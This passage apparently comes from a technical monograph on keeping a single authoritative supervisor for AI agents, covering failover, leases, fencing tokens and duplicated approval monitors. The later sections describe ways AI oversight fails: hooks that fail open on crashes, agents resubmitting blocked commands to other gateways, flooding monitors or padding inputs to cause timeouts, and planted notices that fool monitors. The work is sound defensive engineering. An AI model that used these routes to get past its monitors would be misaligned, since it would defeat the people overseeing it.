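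In the model, the primary sends a heartbeat every 1,000 time units, and the backup tolerates two missed heartbeats. Switches A1 and B1, one on each network, are beside the primary, and A1 is the witness. Switch A3 is beside the backup.

| Scenario | Dual primary? | States explored |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | No | 38 |
| Any controller or switch may fail at any event | Yes | 3,539 |
| The primary fails at time 2,500 | No | 113 |
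| A1 fails at 2,500 | No | 114 |
| A3 fails at 2,500 | No | 146 |
| A1 fails at 2,500 and B1 at 3,500 | No | 187 |
| A1 and B1 both fail at 2,500 | Yes | 70 |
| A disturbance removes the heartbeats on both networks | Yes | 35 |

Afra stops at the first violation, so the counts for those three scenarios do not cover everything the model could do.

When A1 and B1 fail together, the shortcut causes the dual primary. Heartbeats stop on both networks at once, so the backup treats the primary as crashed and takes over at time 4,000 without pinging A1. The primary is still running. It has received no answer from A1 and is trying B1, which is also dead, but it has not yet stepped down. If the backup had pinged A1, the lack of a reply would have kept it passive. When B1 fails 1,000 units after A1, the two timeouts no longer coincide and the backup does not take over by mistake.

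This dual primary might do little damage in practice, because both switches connecting the old primary to the rest of the plant have failed and its commands cannot get through. The scenario in which any component may fail at any event includes this combination of failures among many others.

The temporary loss of heartbeats is more serious, because both controllers can still reach the equipment. Johansson and colleagues give the example of an attacker who blocks only the heartbeats. The backup counts the missing heartbeats, pings the witness and gets a reply, so it takes over. The primary also gets replies to its pings, so it never steps down.

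The flaw is that heartbeats and pings are separate messages, and a fault can block one without affecting the other. Missing heartbeats suggest that the primary is dead, and a reply from the witness shows that the backup can still reach the witness, but together they do not show that the primary is dead or cut off. Any two majorities share a voter, which prevents two primaries only if each voter supports just one candidate. The witness here is a switch that answers pings from both controllers, so each controller counts it as a supporter and appears to have a majority of two out of three.

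The same flaw makes the method unreliable against stalls. Suppose supervisors A and B use a witness of this kind and A's host pauses A for five seconds. B receives no heartbeats, gets a reply from the witness and takes over. When A resumes, it pings the witness, also gets a reply and continues as primary. The witness can help B recognise a broken link, but it can't help B tell a paused supervisor from a dead one. For supervisors on rented virtual machines, stalls may well be the more frequent problem.

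### Leasing the primary role from the witness

Johansson and colleagues removed the shortcut and made the primary lease its role from the witness, so the primary keeps its authority only while it renews the lease. Each ping from the primary now counts as a renewal. The witness records the time of the latest ping, and the backup checks that record before taking over. If an attacker blocks the heartbeats but the primary's pings still reach the witness, the backup can tell from the record that the primary is running and stays passive.

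In the published code, the switch records the order of the pings instead of their times. Its reply to the backup shows whether the previous ping came from the primary. The backup takes over only after two replies in a row show that the previous ping did not come from the primary. If the primary is running, its pings fall between the backup's and prevent a takeover. If the primary has crashed, the backup needs three pings instead of one, which delays the takeover by about two heartbeat periods.

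For this version, Afra explored 15,891 states and 34,053 transitions without finding a dual primary. The paper doesn't specify which failures the run included, and the lines that make controllers and switches crash at random are inactive in the printed code. Rebeca's *Consistency of Distributed Controllers*, the project's web page, reports no violations in the leasing version under failures at any event, failures at fixed times or temporary losses.

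Johansson and colleagues write that this version maintains a single primary in all failure scenarios, but the result applies only to the scenarios in the model. Timed Rebeca gives every component the same clock, and the model fixes each message delay at a few time units, compared with a heartbeat period of 1,000. The two controllers therefore always ping at the same rate, and neither pauses for several heartbeat periods and then resumes.

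Either assumption can fail on real machines. If A stalls for five seconds, B's pings reach the switch with none from A between them, and B takes over as the rule allows. When A resumes, it pings the switch and gets a reply. The printed code lets a primary continue after any reply, no matter who sent the previous ping, so A would remain primary alongside B. The same could happen if A ran several times more slowly than B. To prevent this, A would have to use its own clock to stop before B could start, but even that would not block a command that A sent immediately after a stall.

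The group has continued this work:

- Johansson, Holmgren and colleagues (2024), in *Towards High-Integrity Redundancy Role Leasing*, list requirements and outline a design for a central lease broker for safety-critical controllers. They call it an initial study.
- Sirjani, Lee and colleagues, in *Actors for Timing Analysis of Distributed Redundant Controllers* (2025), calculate the longest message delay that the method can tolerate without a dual primary. They also built a version that can run real controller software against simulated switches that fail, lose messages or delay them. The project page adds that the original method avoids a dual primary if the two network failures are further apart than a threshold, which depends on the heartbeat period and the network delay.
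- Johansson's 2025 thesis leaves a high-integrity version of the lease inside a network switch to future research. It also suggests using switches that check their links as often as once a millisecond, so that the backup would get an answer quickly enough without the shortcut.

*Maxwait* (Paladino, Li and Lee, 2026) describes a more general mechanism that lets designers set how long a component waits for messages before it proceeds without them. A longer wait makes the components more likely to agree but slows their response. For a backup, this setting would make the tradeoff between late and mistaken takeovers explicit, but would not remove it.

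### When neither controller is primary

A system designed to have no primary rather than two must be able to run without one for a while. The test network lost its primary when one network was already broken and the witness then failed. The primary could reach neither the witness nor the backup, so it stepped down. The backup was healthy too, but it stayed passive because it got no reply from the witness.

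Each output module then needs a rule for what to do when commands stop arriving. ABB provides a setting called "Output Set as Predetermined", which makes the module apply a value an engineer chose in advance. A similar setting gives a controller preset values for missing sensor readings. In the experiment, the output kept its last value, which is easy to build but not always safe. A valve that was half open when the commands stopped would stay half open even if the tank behind it were filling up.

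The gap can also last much longer than a failover. Process plants can tolerate a takeover time of up to about 500 milliseconds, according to a study that Johansson and colleagues cite. But when the network recovers, a controller that has stepped down waits for heartbeats from another primary or for a person to approve it as primary, and that person must first make sure that no other controller is active. A controller that has just started also waits, since it might be on the wrong side of a partition.

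Two AI supervisors with a witness would need a similar preset in the gateway. For the refund agent, the gateway could block all payments whenever no supervisor has been in contact for ten seconds, but still let the agent answer questions about opening hours. An agent that moves records between databases might instead finish the current batch and stop. The preset has to remain safe until someone can respond, so if the person on call needs 20 minutes at night, a state that is safe for only one minute is not enough.

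The witness's position also affects whether the surviving supervisor can reach the agent. If the witness is near the supervisors but far from the gateway, a network cut that separates the supervisors and witness from the gateway leaves a primary that can reach the witness but not the agent. Placing the witness close to the gateway makes it more likely that the primary's commands reach the agent.

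## Leases and fencing: making the old controller give up or be ignored

An election can make B primary while A keeps sending commands, because A may never receive the result. Under a lease, A receives the end time of its authority in advance, so it can stop without any further message. Fencing makes the gateway reject A's commands whether or not A has stopped.

### Authority with an expiry time

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for file servers. A workstation keeps a copy of a file to avoid fetching it each time, but the copy goes out of date if someone else changes the original. If the workstation holds a ten-second lease, for example, the server lets nobody change the file during that time unless the workstation agrees. If the workstation doesn't respond, the server waits for the lease to expire. An unreachable workstation therefore delays a change by about ten seconds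 at most, and the server doesn't need to determine whether the workstation has failed.

Short leases must be renewed more often, but the extra traffic falls quickly as the term grows. Gray and Cheriton calculated, using measurements from an experimental operating system called V, that a ten-second lease cuts the messages needed to keep copies consistent to 10 per cent of the number needed when every read requires a check. Total server traffic would then be 4.5 per cent higher than with leases that never expire. A server that restarts after a crash may have lost its record of which leases it granted, but it can wait for the longest term it ever granted before it allows any change.

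One of the two supervisors holds the primary role on a lease from a lease service, preferably a group of machines that decides by majority. The service grants A the role for ten seconds, and A asks for a renewal every second. If A crashes, the service can appoint B once the lease has run out. A would keep a ten-second lease through the monthly five-second stall, but a real crash could leave the agent without a supervisor for ten seconds. Choosing a lease length therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing a timeout.

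### How early the holder must stop

A and the lease service each measure the ten seconds on their own clock, and A must stop before the service appoints another controller. Message delays or differences in clock speed can reverse that order.

Suppose A sends a request to renew its ten-second lease at noon, the service receives it 0.2 seconds later, and the reply takes another 0.3 seconds. If A counted ten seconds from the reply, it would act until 10.5 seconds after noon, although the service could appoint B at 10.2 seconds. A must therefore count from the moment it sent the request, so that the service always starts counting later than A. A slow network then shortens the usable part of the lease but cannot create a second primary.

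For clock speed, let *r* be the largest fraction by which any clock runs fast or slow. In the worst case, A's clock is slow and the service's clock is fast. If the service waits *D* seconds by its own clock, at least *D*/(1 + *r*) real seconds pass. If A acts for *H* seconds by its own clock, up to *H*/(1 − *r*) real seconds pass. A stops in time if

*H*/(1 − *r*) ≤ *D*/(1 + *r*)

Solving for *H* gives *H* ≤ *D*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), so the safety margin is

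*D* − *H* ≥ 2*rD*/(1 + *r*)

If no clock gains or loses more than 100 parts per million, or 8.6 seconds a day, a ten-second lease needs a margin of 2 milliseconds, so A may act for 9.998 seconds after it sends a request. A one-hour lease needs a margin of 0.72 seconds.

*PaxosLease Revisited* (Trencséni, 2026) states the same condition and gives a machine-checked proof of the arithmetic. *Nerio* (2011) gets the same margin by having the holder count (1 − *r*)δ seconds and the grantor (1 + *r*)δ. If A's clock is fast or the service's clock is slow, A only stops earlier than necessary. The clocks must run at similar speeds, as those on cloud machines typically do according to *Bodega* (2025), but they don't have to show the same time.

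Other designs compare timestamps from different machines, so they need synchronised clocks. *LeaseGuard* (2025), a paper on leases for Raft, reports an average clock error below 50 microseconds on the Amazon servers it used. Ordinary clock error is probably a minor risk for leases that last seconds, although an average doesn't show the worst case.

Clocks that jump are more dangerous. A computer's time of day can jump forwards or backwards when an administrator or a time server corrects it, so a lease timer should use a counter of elapsed time. Trencséni audited Keyspace and ScalienDB, two older database systems he had helped write, and found that every lease timer in them used the time of day.

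The audit also found errors in the logic. Both systems use PaxosLease, a protocol published in 2012 in which a majority of machines grants a lease without writing it to disk. In the original version, a machine could replace one process's live lease with another's if the new request had a high enough number. If one of three machines then restarted and lost its record of earlier promises, two processes could hold the lease at once. In the corrected version, a machine never replaces another owner's live lease, and a restarted machine refuses all requests until any lease it may have lost its record of has expired.

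A model checker explored more than five billion states of the corrected protocol without finding two owners at once. The exhaustive checks covered at most two competing processes and three machines that grant leases. Trencséni did not reproduce the faults on the original programs, but the protocol's history shows that a lease protocol can seem sound for more than a decade and still have flaws that appear only when events happen in an unusual order.

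### A pause between the check and the command

Even with a correct lease, A can stall after its last check and send a command after the lease has expired. Kleppmann (2016) points out that no additional check can prevent this.

The database HBase once had this fault. Many programming languages pause a program to reclaim unused memory, and Kleppmann reports that such pauses have sometimes lasted several minutes. A slow network can have the same effect on a program that never pauses. In one incident at GitHub, packets were delayed by about 90 seconds, long enough for a command sent under a valid lease to arrive after the lease had ended.

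A could stop a second early instead of 2 milliseconds early, which would cover pauses and delays shorter than a second. But no margin covers every pause or delay, because nobody knows how long the longest one could be. Trencséni lists paused processes among the limitations of his corrected protocol.

### An epoch number that the gateway checks

Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, an epoch number that the lease service issues to each new leaseholder. The holder attaches it to every command, and the controlled system rejects any command whose number is lower than the highest it has received.

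The table shows what happens if A and B use a three-second lease and A stalls for five seconds. The agent is paused while a staff member reviews a batch of refunds.

| Seconds | Event | Gateway that ignores epochs | Gateway that checks epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | A, the primary in epoch 7, sends a renewal request. | Agent paused | Agent paused, highest epoch 7 |
| 0.4 | The member of staff approves the batch. A checks its lease, finds 2.6 seconds left and stalls before it can send "resume". | Agent paused | Agent paused, highest epoch 7 |
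| 3.1 | A's lease has expired. The lease service makes B primary in epoch 8. | Agent paused | Agent paused, highest epoch 7 |
| 3.2 | B sends its epoch to the gateway. | Agent paused | Agent paused, highest epoch 8 |
| 4.0 | The member of staff notices a stolen account and withdraws the approval. B orders the agent to stay paused. | Agent paused | Agent paused, highest epoch 8 |
| 5.4 | The stall ends and A sends "resume", marked with epoch 7. | Agent pays the refunds | Gateway rejects the command, agent stays paused |

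The gateway's decision does not depend on whether A is alive or whether A wrongly treats the lease as its own. A detects from the rejection that another supervisor has replaced it.

This protection depends on several details:

- B must register its epoch with the gateway before it reads the agent's state. Otherwise A could change the state after B has read it but before B's first command arrives.
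- The gateway must check the epoch and carry out the command as one indivisible step. If it could stall between them, it would have the same gap as A. The delayed Enactor in the AWS outage checked its plan only once, before it started work.
- The gateway must save the highest epoch to disk. If it forgot the number in a restart, it would accept A's old command.
- The numbers must never fall. PaxosLease numbers its requests, but a restarted process can win a new lease with a lower number than its previous one, so those numbers would not work as epochs. Kleppmann suggests numbers from ZooKeeper, a service that programs use to coordinate with each other.
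- Every route to the agent's tools must pass through a gateway that checks. If A also has the password to the payment service, it can go around the gateway.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) applies the same rule to AI systems that write software, under the heading "A lease is not write authority". In its example, worker A is healthy and behaves correctly given the information it has, but it has not been notified that its task has passed to worker B. A's change is stopped only by an epoch check at the point where the change would take effect. B's change carries the current epoch, which makes it eligible for the usual validation but does not prove it correct.

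The monograph draws on 164 scholarly works, 100 records from practitioners, 29 benchmark records and 17 cases from the author's own systems. Its advice on fencing comes from distributed systems, where the mechanism is well established. The example of workers A and B illustrates the rule but doesn't show how often coding agents need it.

### The Redlock dispute

Kleppmann was criticising Redlock, a method for granting locks with Redis, a widely used data store. In *The Redlock Algorithm*, a program records the time and requests the same lock from five independent Redis servers, each of which deletes the lock after a set period. The program then checks how long the requests took. If at least three servers granted the lock and the period has not run out, the program holds the lock for the set period minus the time the requests took and an allowance for clock drift.

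Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that prevent serious harm. The first kind might stop two programs from doing the same calculation, and an occasional failure matters little. The second kind prevents harm such as corrupted data or the wrong dose of a drug. He argues that one Redis server is enough for the first kind and that Redlock is not safe enough for the second.

One of his reasons is that Redlock gives the holder a random value instead of a rising number, so the controlled system cannot recognise an outdated holder. Another is that Redlock's safety depends on clocks. Suppose one program gets the lock from servers 1, 2 and 3, and then server 3's clock jumps forward and its copy of the lock expires early. A second program can now get the lock from servers 3, 4 and 5. Both programs then have a majority of the five servers, because server 3 granted the lock to each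 of them.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who designed Redlock and writes as antirez (2016), replied the next day that Redlock only needs clocks to run at similar speeds, perhaps within 10 per cent, and that administrators can prevent jumps. He also agreed that Redis should switch to a clock that does not jump. Kleppmann had described a program that freezes while the servers' replies are on their way, then resumes and treats an expired lock as valid. Sanfilippo answered that Redlock's second clock reading catches this, and he is right as long as the clock keeps running during the freeze. A freeze after that reading is still dangerous, but that is true of every lock that expires.

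Sanfilippo's best argument is that a system that can reject outdated commands already has a way to handle conflicts, so it hardly needs a strong lock. People need locks most when the controlled system can't make this check, for example when a program moves physical objects or calls another company's service. He adds that a random value is enough where a check is possible. The lock holder writes its value to the resource, then makes its change only if that value is still there.

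Checking a random value at the gateway prevents two programs from overwriting each other's data, but it does not establish which one is in charge. If controller A wakes from a stall after controller B has written its value, A can replace B's value with its own. The gateway would then refuse B, the rightful primary, because random values have no order and the gateway has no way to determine that B's is newer.

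Kleppmann's argument is stronger for AI supervisors, because a second primary could do serious harm and the designers usually build the gateway themselves, so they can make it check epochs. Sanfilippo's objection applies to systems behind the gateway that don't support epochs, such as a bank or a mail server.

Kleppmann added a note saying that the reply made some good points but that he stood by his conclusions. The two positions have since moved closer. *The Redlock Algorithm* is part of a documentation site that Sanfilippo presented as a resource for coding agents. It recommends using fencing tokens for critical applications, and using systems such as etcd or ZooKeeper when absolute correctness is needed. It also lists leader election as a suitable use of Redlock, which is reasonable only where a short period with two leaders does little harm.

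### Switching off the old primary

If the controlled system cannot check epochs, B can have A switched off before it takes over. Engineers call this STONITH, short for "shoot the other node in the head". B orders a device that controls A's electricity to turn A off, then waits for confirmation. If A runs on a rented virtual machine, B would ask the cloud provider to stop the machine. This prevents A from resuming and sending commands if it was only frozen, and does no harm if A was already dead.

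The weak point is that B may get no confirmation that A is off. Suppose the power controller is a management card inside A's server and the server loses power. The card loses power too, so B's order gets no answer. B's order also gets no answer if a network failure cuts B off from both A and the card, even though A is still running. B again cannot tell the two cases apart, so it must risk having either no primary or two.

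A power controller with its own electricity supply and network connection makes this less likely. Another option is a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts A's machine unless A's program regularly resets it. B only has to wait longer than the timer's limit plus a margin for clock error, and does not need to reach the circuit. The circuit keeps counting while A's program is frozen, whereas a lease check inside the program stops. But on a virtual machine, a simulated watchdog may freeze along with the program.

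Forced power-off has other drawbacks:

- If only the link between A and B fails, each may order the other switched off, leaving the agent with no supervisor. Requiring a majority vote before such an order prevents this.
- A false suspicion takes a healthy supervisor out of service until it restarts, and any records that it had not yet saved or copied are lost.
- A command that A has already sent may still be travelling through the network and can arrive after A is off.

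A milder method blocks A's access but leaves A's machine running. Some shared disks accept commands only from machines that hold a registered key, so B can shut A out by changing the key. B could also have A's password for the payment service revoked. Revoking it works only if the service checks the password on every request, because a service that keeps A logged in for an hour could accept its requests until that hour ends.

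### Actions that have already left

Suppose A approves a €200 refund while it is still the rightful primary. The gateway forwards the request to the bank, and A crashes before anyone records the bank's reply. An expired lease or a new epoch cannot recall the request. When B takes over, it finds a refund with no recorded result. If B repeats the request, the customer may receive €400, and if it does not, the customer may receive nothing.

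Jarmak describes a way to recover from this:

1. Before the request leaves, the program saves a record of what it intends to do, together with a unique identifier, often called an idempotency key.
2. It sends the request with that key.
3. It saves the result.

If the program crashes between steps 2 and 3, its replacement finds the unfinished record and resends the request with the same key. A bank that has already paid returns the earlier result. If the bank does not support such keys, someone has to compare the bank's records with the supervisor's before anyone resends the request.

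A must write the key to disk before sending the first request, because a key held only in memory is lost if A crashes. The bank must also keep the key long enough to recognize late retries. If it deletes keys after 24 hours and B retries a request after a weekend outage, the bank pays twice.

Deleting a file is idempotent, but a delayed order can still delete the wrong file. If an order to delete "report.txt" arrives after B has created a new file with that name, the new file is lost, so the order should identify a particular version of the file. An idempotency key cannot restore a file deleted by a valid order that was given for a bad reason, so the gateway might first move the file to a holding area and delete it a day later. Payments and emails can be held back like this only if the designer adds a delay before sending.

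Jarmak also sets out a recovery test in which engineers kill the worker at five points in a task to check whether its replacement recognises and suppresses repeated actions. The points range from before the work starts to after the program has saved the result, and include the gap between an outside action and its record. For a pair of supervisors, the most important point to test is the gap between sending a command and recording its result.

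### Budgets that refund too early

The same uncertainty can break a spending limit. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which a coordinator may make two paid actions and gives one to each of two AI workers:

1. Worker B uses its action.
2. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. A's controller times out, declares A dead and returns A's unused action to the coordinator.
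4. The coordinator gives the returned action to B, which uses it.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The workers have now made three payments when they had permission for only two, although every calculation looked correct at the time. The error was treating the timeout as proof that A had not paid.

In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the money for an action stays reserved until a trusted record shows that the action happened or did not happen. If nobody can establish the outcome, the coordinator can write the money off but cannot spend it again. At every moment, the following amounts must add up to the original budget:

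available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

"In transit" covers money moving between workers, and "quarantined" covers actions already sent whose outcome is unknown. Suppose supervisors A and B share a refund limit of €1,000 an hour, and A has sent €600 of refunds that the bank has not yet confirmed when B takes over. B can then approve only €400 that hour, unless the bank reports that it did not pay some of A's refunds.

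A new epoch lets the gateway refuse new payments from A, but it does not prove that A's earlier payments failed.

Zhu and Wang also prove that two groups separated by a network partition risk overspending if both are free to spend the same unallocated money. To let both sides keep working, the designer must divide the budget in advance. Giving A and B €500 each keeps the total within €1,000 even if both act as primary. But if A crashes with its €500 unspent, B cannot safely claim that money until the gateway has fenced A and someone has settled A's unfinished payments.

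The tests of the design used two programs that explore the states of a small model, and experiments that crashed processes storing their records in SQLite, a small database. Spending stayed within the budget in all the tested crashes, repeated messages, partitions and late payments. The tests also caught deliberately broken versions, including one that refunded money after a timeout. The proofs assume that every paid action passes through a trusted gateway that reports outcomes correctly. The evidence does not cover production systems.

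### Testing controllers with outdated information

Fencing cannot help when the rightful primary acts on outdated information. In the first refund example, B resumed the agent because its copy of A's record was older than the pause. B's command would have carried the current epoch, so the gateway would have accepted it.

In *Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers* (2022), Sun, Luo and colleagues tested Kubernetes controllers with Sieve, a tool they built to find faults of this kind. These controllers are programs that repeatedly compare the actual state of a group of machines with the desired state and issue commands to remove the difference. They often work from a copy of the state that can be out of date.

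Sieve first runs a test normally and records how the state changes. It then repeats the test, but crashes the controller partway through a series of commands, shows it an old version of the state, or hides a brief change from it. A correct controller should recover from any of these and reach the same result, so Sieve reports any run with a different result.

Sieve found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers, of which developers had confirmed 35 and fixed 22 by the time of publication. About 3.5 per cent of its reports were false alarms. The bugs came from all three kinds of disturbance, not only from outdated information. The tests did not measure how often such bugs appear in normal use.

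A team with two AI supervisors, A and B, could run a similar test without special tools. The team would pause the agent through A, stop A, and start B with a copy of A's record from ten seconds earlier. B should ask the gateway or a person why the agent is paused before it sends "resume".

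## Duplicated monitors that approve or block an agent's actions

A company can run two monitors at the same time without creating a dual primary, because a verdict changes nothing until a gateway acts on it. If monitor A returns "allow" and monitor B returns "block" for the same command, the gateway applies the rule its designers chose and the agent gets one result. This doesn't apply to a monitor that can revoke a password or pause the agent, because that monitor is also a supervisor. Duplicating the gateway causes the problems of two active controllers, because the gateway changes the outside world.

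The rule for combining the monitors' verdicts matters a great deal. Suppose each monitor wrongly allows 5 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 5% | 2% |
| Two monitors, one approval is enough | 9.75% | 0.04% |
| Two monitors, both must approve | 0.25% | 3.96% |

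A gateway could also act on the first verdict it receives. This shortens the wait but may favour approvals, because a language model that writes out its reasons before blocking takes longer than one that returns only "allow".

### Two gateways and one refund

Suppose an agent proposes a €200 refund to gateway 1, which obtains an approval and pays. The confirmation is lost, so the agent's software resends the proposal, this time to gateway 2. Gateway 2 also obtains an approval and pays, so the customer receives €400. Both approvals were correct, since the refund was legitimate each time. An idempotency key created with the original proposal would prevent the second payment, if the bank supports such keys.

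Two gateways can also reach opposite decisions. Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same monitor may block a command once and allow it the next time. If gateway 1 blocks a harmful command, the agent can try gateway 2, and the command runs if gateway 2 allows it. If a monitor wrongly allows 5 per cent of harmful actions, an agent that can submit the same command ten times has a 40 per cent chance of getting it through.

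To prevent this, the gateways can share a record of verdicts, in which the first final verdict on an action binds all of them. The record should depend on a majority of machines, because a network partition could otherwise leave each gateway with its own copy. A reworded command counts as a new action, so the gateways also need a limit on attempts, after which a person decides.

Single-use approvals need a shared record too. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a program that authorises an agent's actions from outside the agent's process. ARYA Labs, where Dobrin and Chmiel work, makes the program. Each approval carries an expiry time and a number valid only once, so the program can refuse a repeat. If two gateways kept separate lists of used numbers, each would accept the same approval once.

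The action must also stay the same between approval and execution. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) presents an experimental operating system that checks every call an agent makes to an outside tool. The attacks that Son lists as outside the design's scope include one in which another program changes what a file path leads to after the gateway checks the path as text and before the tool looks up the file. The tool then opens a file that no monitor has approved.

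### What a missing verdict can mean

When a deadline passes without a verdict, the gateway can respond in four ways.

| Response | If the action is harmless | If the action is harmful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | It goes ahead | It goes ahead unchecked | Delaying the monitor disables it |
| Refuse | It fails or waits for a person | It stays blocked | An outage stops the agent |
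| Ask the same monitor again | It goes ahead after a delay | The monitor can still block it | Repeated requests add to an overload |
| Ask a backup monitor | It goes ahead if the backup approves | The result depends on the backup | The backup may be weaker or lack information |

The last two responses only postpone the choice, because the second request can also time out. The gateway eventually has to treat silence as either approval or refusal.

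If a system treats silence as approval, its security depends partly on how fast the monitor responds. Any action whose verdict arrives late goes ahead unchecked, and these actions are unlikely to be a random sample. Long inputs take longer to read, so an agent could hide a harmful command in a very long one. An attacker could also flood the monitor with requests before attempting a harmful action.

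If silence means refusal, the same ten actions fail, and staff can approve the harmless ones later. The delay does not let any harmful action through. Dobrin and Chmiel similarly note that an attacker who overwhelms their program causes an outage but does not get around the control.

If doing nothing is safe, refusing an action only reduces availability, but doing nothing may be unsafe halfway through a task. When an agent moves money between two accounts, for example, the gateway can get a verdict on both the withdrawal and the deposit before executing either, so that a refusal doesn't stop the transfer halfway.

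The gateway also needs a rule for late verdicts. Suppose the primary monitor misses its deadline, the backup returns "allow", and then the primary's "block" arrives. If the gateway hasn't started the action, it can still apply the block. Each request also needs its own number, so that the gateway cannot mistake a late "allow" for the answer to the next request.

### What agent tools do when a check fails

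Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach their own checks, called hooks, which run at set moments such as just before a tool call. In one of Anthropic's examples, a hook returns "deny" when it finds a command that deletes whole folders, and Claude Code then blocks the call. A hook can also block by returning the number 2 as its exit code when it finishes.

According to Anthropic's documentation from July 2025, exit code 0 means success. For any other code except 2, Claude Code shows the user an error and continues. A Python program normally exits with code 1 when it crashes, so a check that crashes lets the command through unless something else stops it.

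The third-party guide *claude code hooks* describes the same default for hooks that call a web service. A time-out, failed connection or error reply does not block the action, so a monitor attached this way fails open. Claude Code waits up to 600 seconds for a reply unless the user sets another limit. The default suits a hook that only formats code, since a crash there should not stop the work, but it is a poor choice for a safety check. Newer versions reportedly let users choose to block the action when a hook fails.

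Users can also make the check fail closed. A small program on the user's machine can request a verdict from the remote monitor and exit with code 2 if it gets an error or no answer. The program needs its own deadline, shorter than Claude Code's, because it can't return a code once Claude Code has cancelled the hook.

Anthropic also states that hooks for the same event run in parallel, so a user can attach two monitors to every command. If one crashes, the other can still block the command. But an outage at a model provider they share can disable both, and by default every command then goes ahead.

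By contrast, Dobrin and Chmiel's program denies an action if the check is unreachable, returns an error or sends a reply with an invalid signature. The agent also does not start without the program, and stops taking consequential actions if it loses contact with it for too long. The developers used automated proof tools to check the code that makes each decision, and report no successful bypass in 6,240 authorisation requests. The proof does not show whether a company has routed every action through that code.

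Son's gateway also denies every tool call when the language model that judges the calls is unavailable. Falling back on its simpler checks, such as permissions, rate limits and searches for known attack phrases, would keep the gateway running during an outage, but with much weaker oversight. When Son tested the gateway without the language model on 101 tool calls, 37 of them dangerous, its F1 score fell from 0.789 to 0.357. The F1 score combines missed attacks and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

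### A backup monitor that judges differently

A backup monitor from a different provider protects against an outage at the first provider, but it may approve an action the primary was about to block. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, measured how much monitors can differ in what they approve. The monitors checked an AI agent's proposed payments to suppliers, and an attacker planted false notices in the records the monitors read.

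One notice claimed that a supplier's bank account had changed and asked for approval. DeepSeek-V3.2, an openly available model, approved 22 of the 52 frauds in which it read this notice. Three closed models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, approved none.

Suppose a company uses one of the closed models as its primary monitor and DeepSeek as the backup, and the primary times out on 1 per cent of requests. On average, the notice would get about 0.4 per cent of such frauds approved. But an attacker who can make the primary time out would always face the backup, and would get about 42 per cent approved.

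A stricter backup can cause the opposite problem. When Zanolini added a line to an invoice that looked like a trace of tampering, Opus refused 30 per cent of correct payments, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek refused none. Switching from Astra to Opus could therefore block some correct payments that Astra would approve.

Designers can limit the damage from a weaker backup by letting it approve only actions that staff can reverse, and by having the primary review those approvals once it recovers. They should test both monitors on the same cases before relying on either. If monitors return a suspicion score instead of a verdict, each needs its own threshold, because 0.8 from one model may not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

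### A backup monitor without the history

Some harmful plans consist of steps that look harmless individually. Son gives the example of an agent that reads a file of account details and then posts text to a website. A primary monitor that has followed the session can connect the two steps, but a backup that takes over between them without the history receives only what looks like an ordinary web post.

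An experiment on a different kind of software shows how this happens in a failover. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that coordinates AI agents working on shared documents. Like a monitor, it accepts or rejects what agents submit. It uses a log of which version of each document every agent has read. If one of those documents has changed by the time an agent submits its work, the server rejects the work and the agent must read the new version.

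The log originally existed only on the leading server. After a failover, the new leader had an empty log, so it could not detect that an agent had read an outdated version. In the improved design, the leader also copies every entry to the other servers through Raft. Khan tested it in 30 trials on three servers:

1. An agent read a document, and the leader copied the log entry to the other servers.
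2. Khan killed the leader, and the others elected a new one, typically in about two seconds.
3. A second agent changed the document.
4. The first agent submitted work that relied on the old version.

The new leader rejected the outdated work in all 30 trials, but with so few trials, the true success rate could be as low as 89 per cent. The trials also did not test a crash within about five milliseconds of a read, which can still lose the log entry because the server answers an agent before it has finished copying the entry.

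An empty history is dangerous because a monitor cannot tell it from a history in which nothing suspicious happened. The gateway can prevent this by numbering the actions in each session. A backup that receives action 41 but has no record of the first 40 can then refuse to approve the action until it has loaded them.

A simpler design keeps the history in the gateway's own storage and sends it to whichever monitor gives the verdict. The gateway should finish saving a copy of each action before executing it. This adds a few milliseconds to a check that may take seconds. The history of a long session takes longer to send, and a smaller backup model may not be able to read all of it at once.

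### Monitors that one attack can fool together

Running several monitors at once avoids the handover, but it only helps if they don't all make the same mistake. Zanolini argues that designers should ask which monitors can fail together, instead of how many can fail, and should ask this separately for approving harmful actions and for failing to approve good ones. An approve-fooled set is a group of monitors that one attack can trick into approving a harmful action. A reject-fooled set is a group that fails to approve a good action. Silent monitors, such as those that have crashed, belong in reject-fooled sets because they approve nothing.

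No rule for combining verdicts can be both safe and useful if every monitor belongs to either a set that can be fooled together into approving a bad action or a set that can be fooled together into rejecting a good one. Suppose monitor A reads invoices and can be fooled by a forged one, while an attacker can talk monitors B and C into rejecting good payments. In the first case, the invoice is forged, and A approves it while B and C reject it. In the second, the payment is correct, but a planted note makes B and C reject it, so only A approves. The gateway receives the same three verdicts in both cases, so its rule must either allow the fraud or block the correct payment.

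For the main experiment, Zanolini paired each of four small language models with each of three records (the invoice, the company's accounting record and the supplier's website) to make twelve monitors. Each monitor read its one record and the agent's written justification for the payment. An attacker could forge a record or plant a persuasive note in a record or in the justification. Zanolini fixed the hypotheses and success criteria before the tests.

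The sets of monitors fooled into approving were exactly the three groups that each shared a record, so a forged invoice fooled the invoice readers and almost never any others. The sets fooled into rejecting contained eight to ten monitors and included readers of all three records, because a note in the justification reached every monitor and fooled the susceptible ones.

The natural rule is therefore to pay only if the approving monitors have read at least two different records. Zanolini compared this rule with vote-counting rules on attacks that were not used to choose the rules.

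| Rule | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|
| Approvals from two different records | 0.9% |
| Votes weighted by each monitor's past accuracy | 7.4% |
| Best fixed number of approvals | 33.2% |
| Majority | 57.1% |

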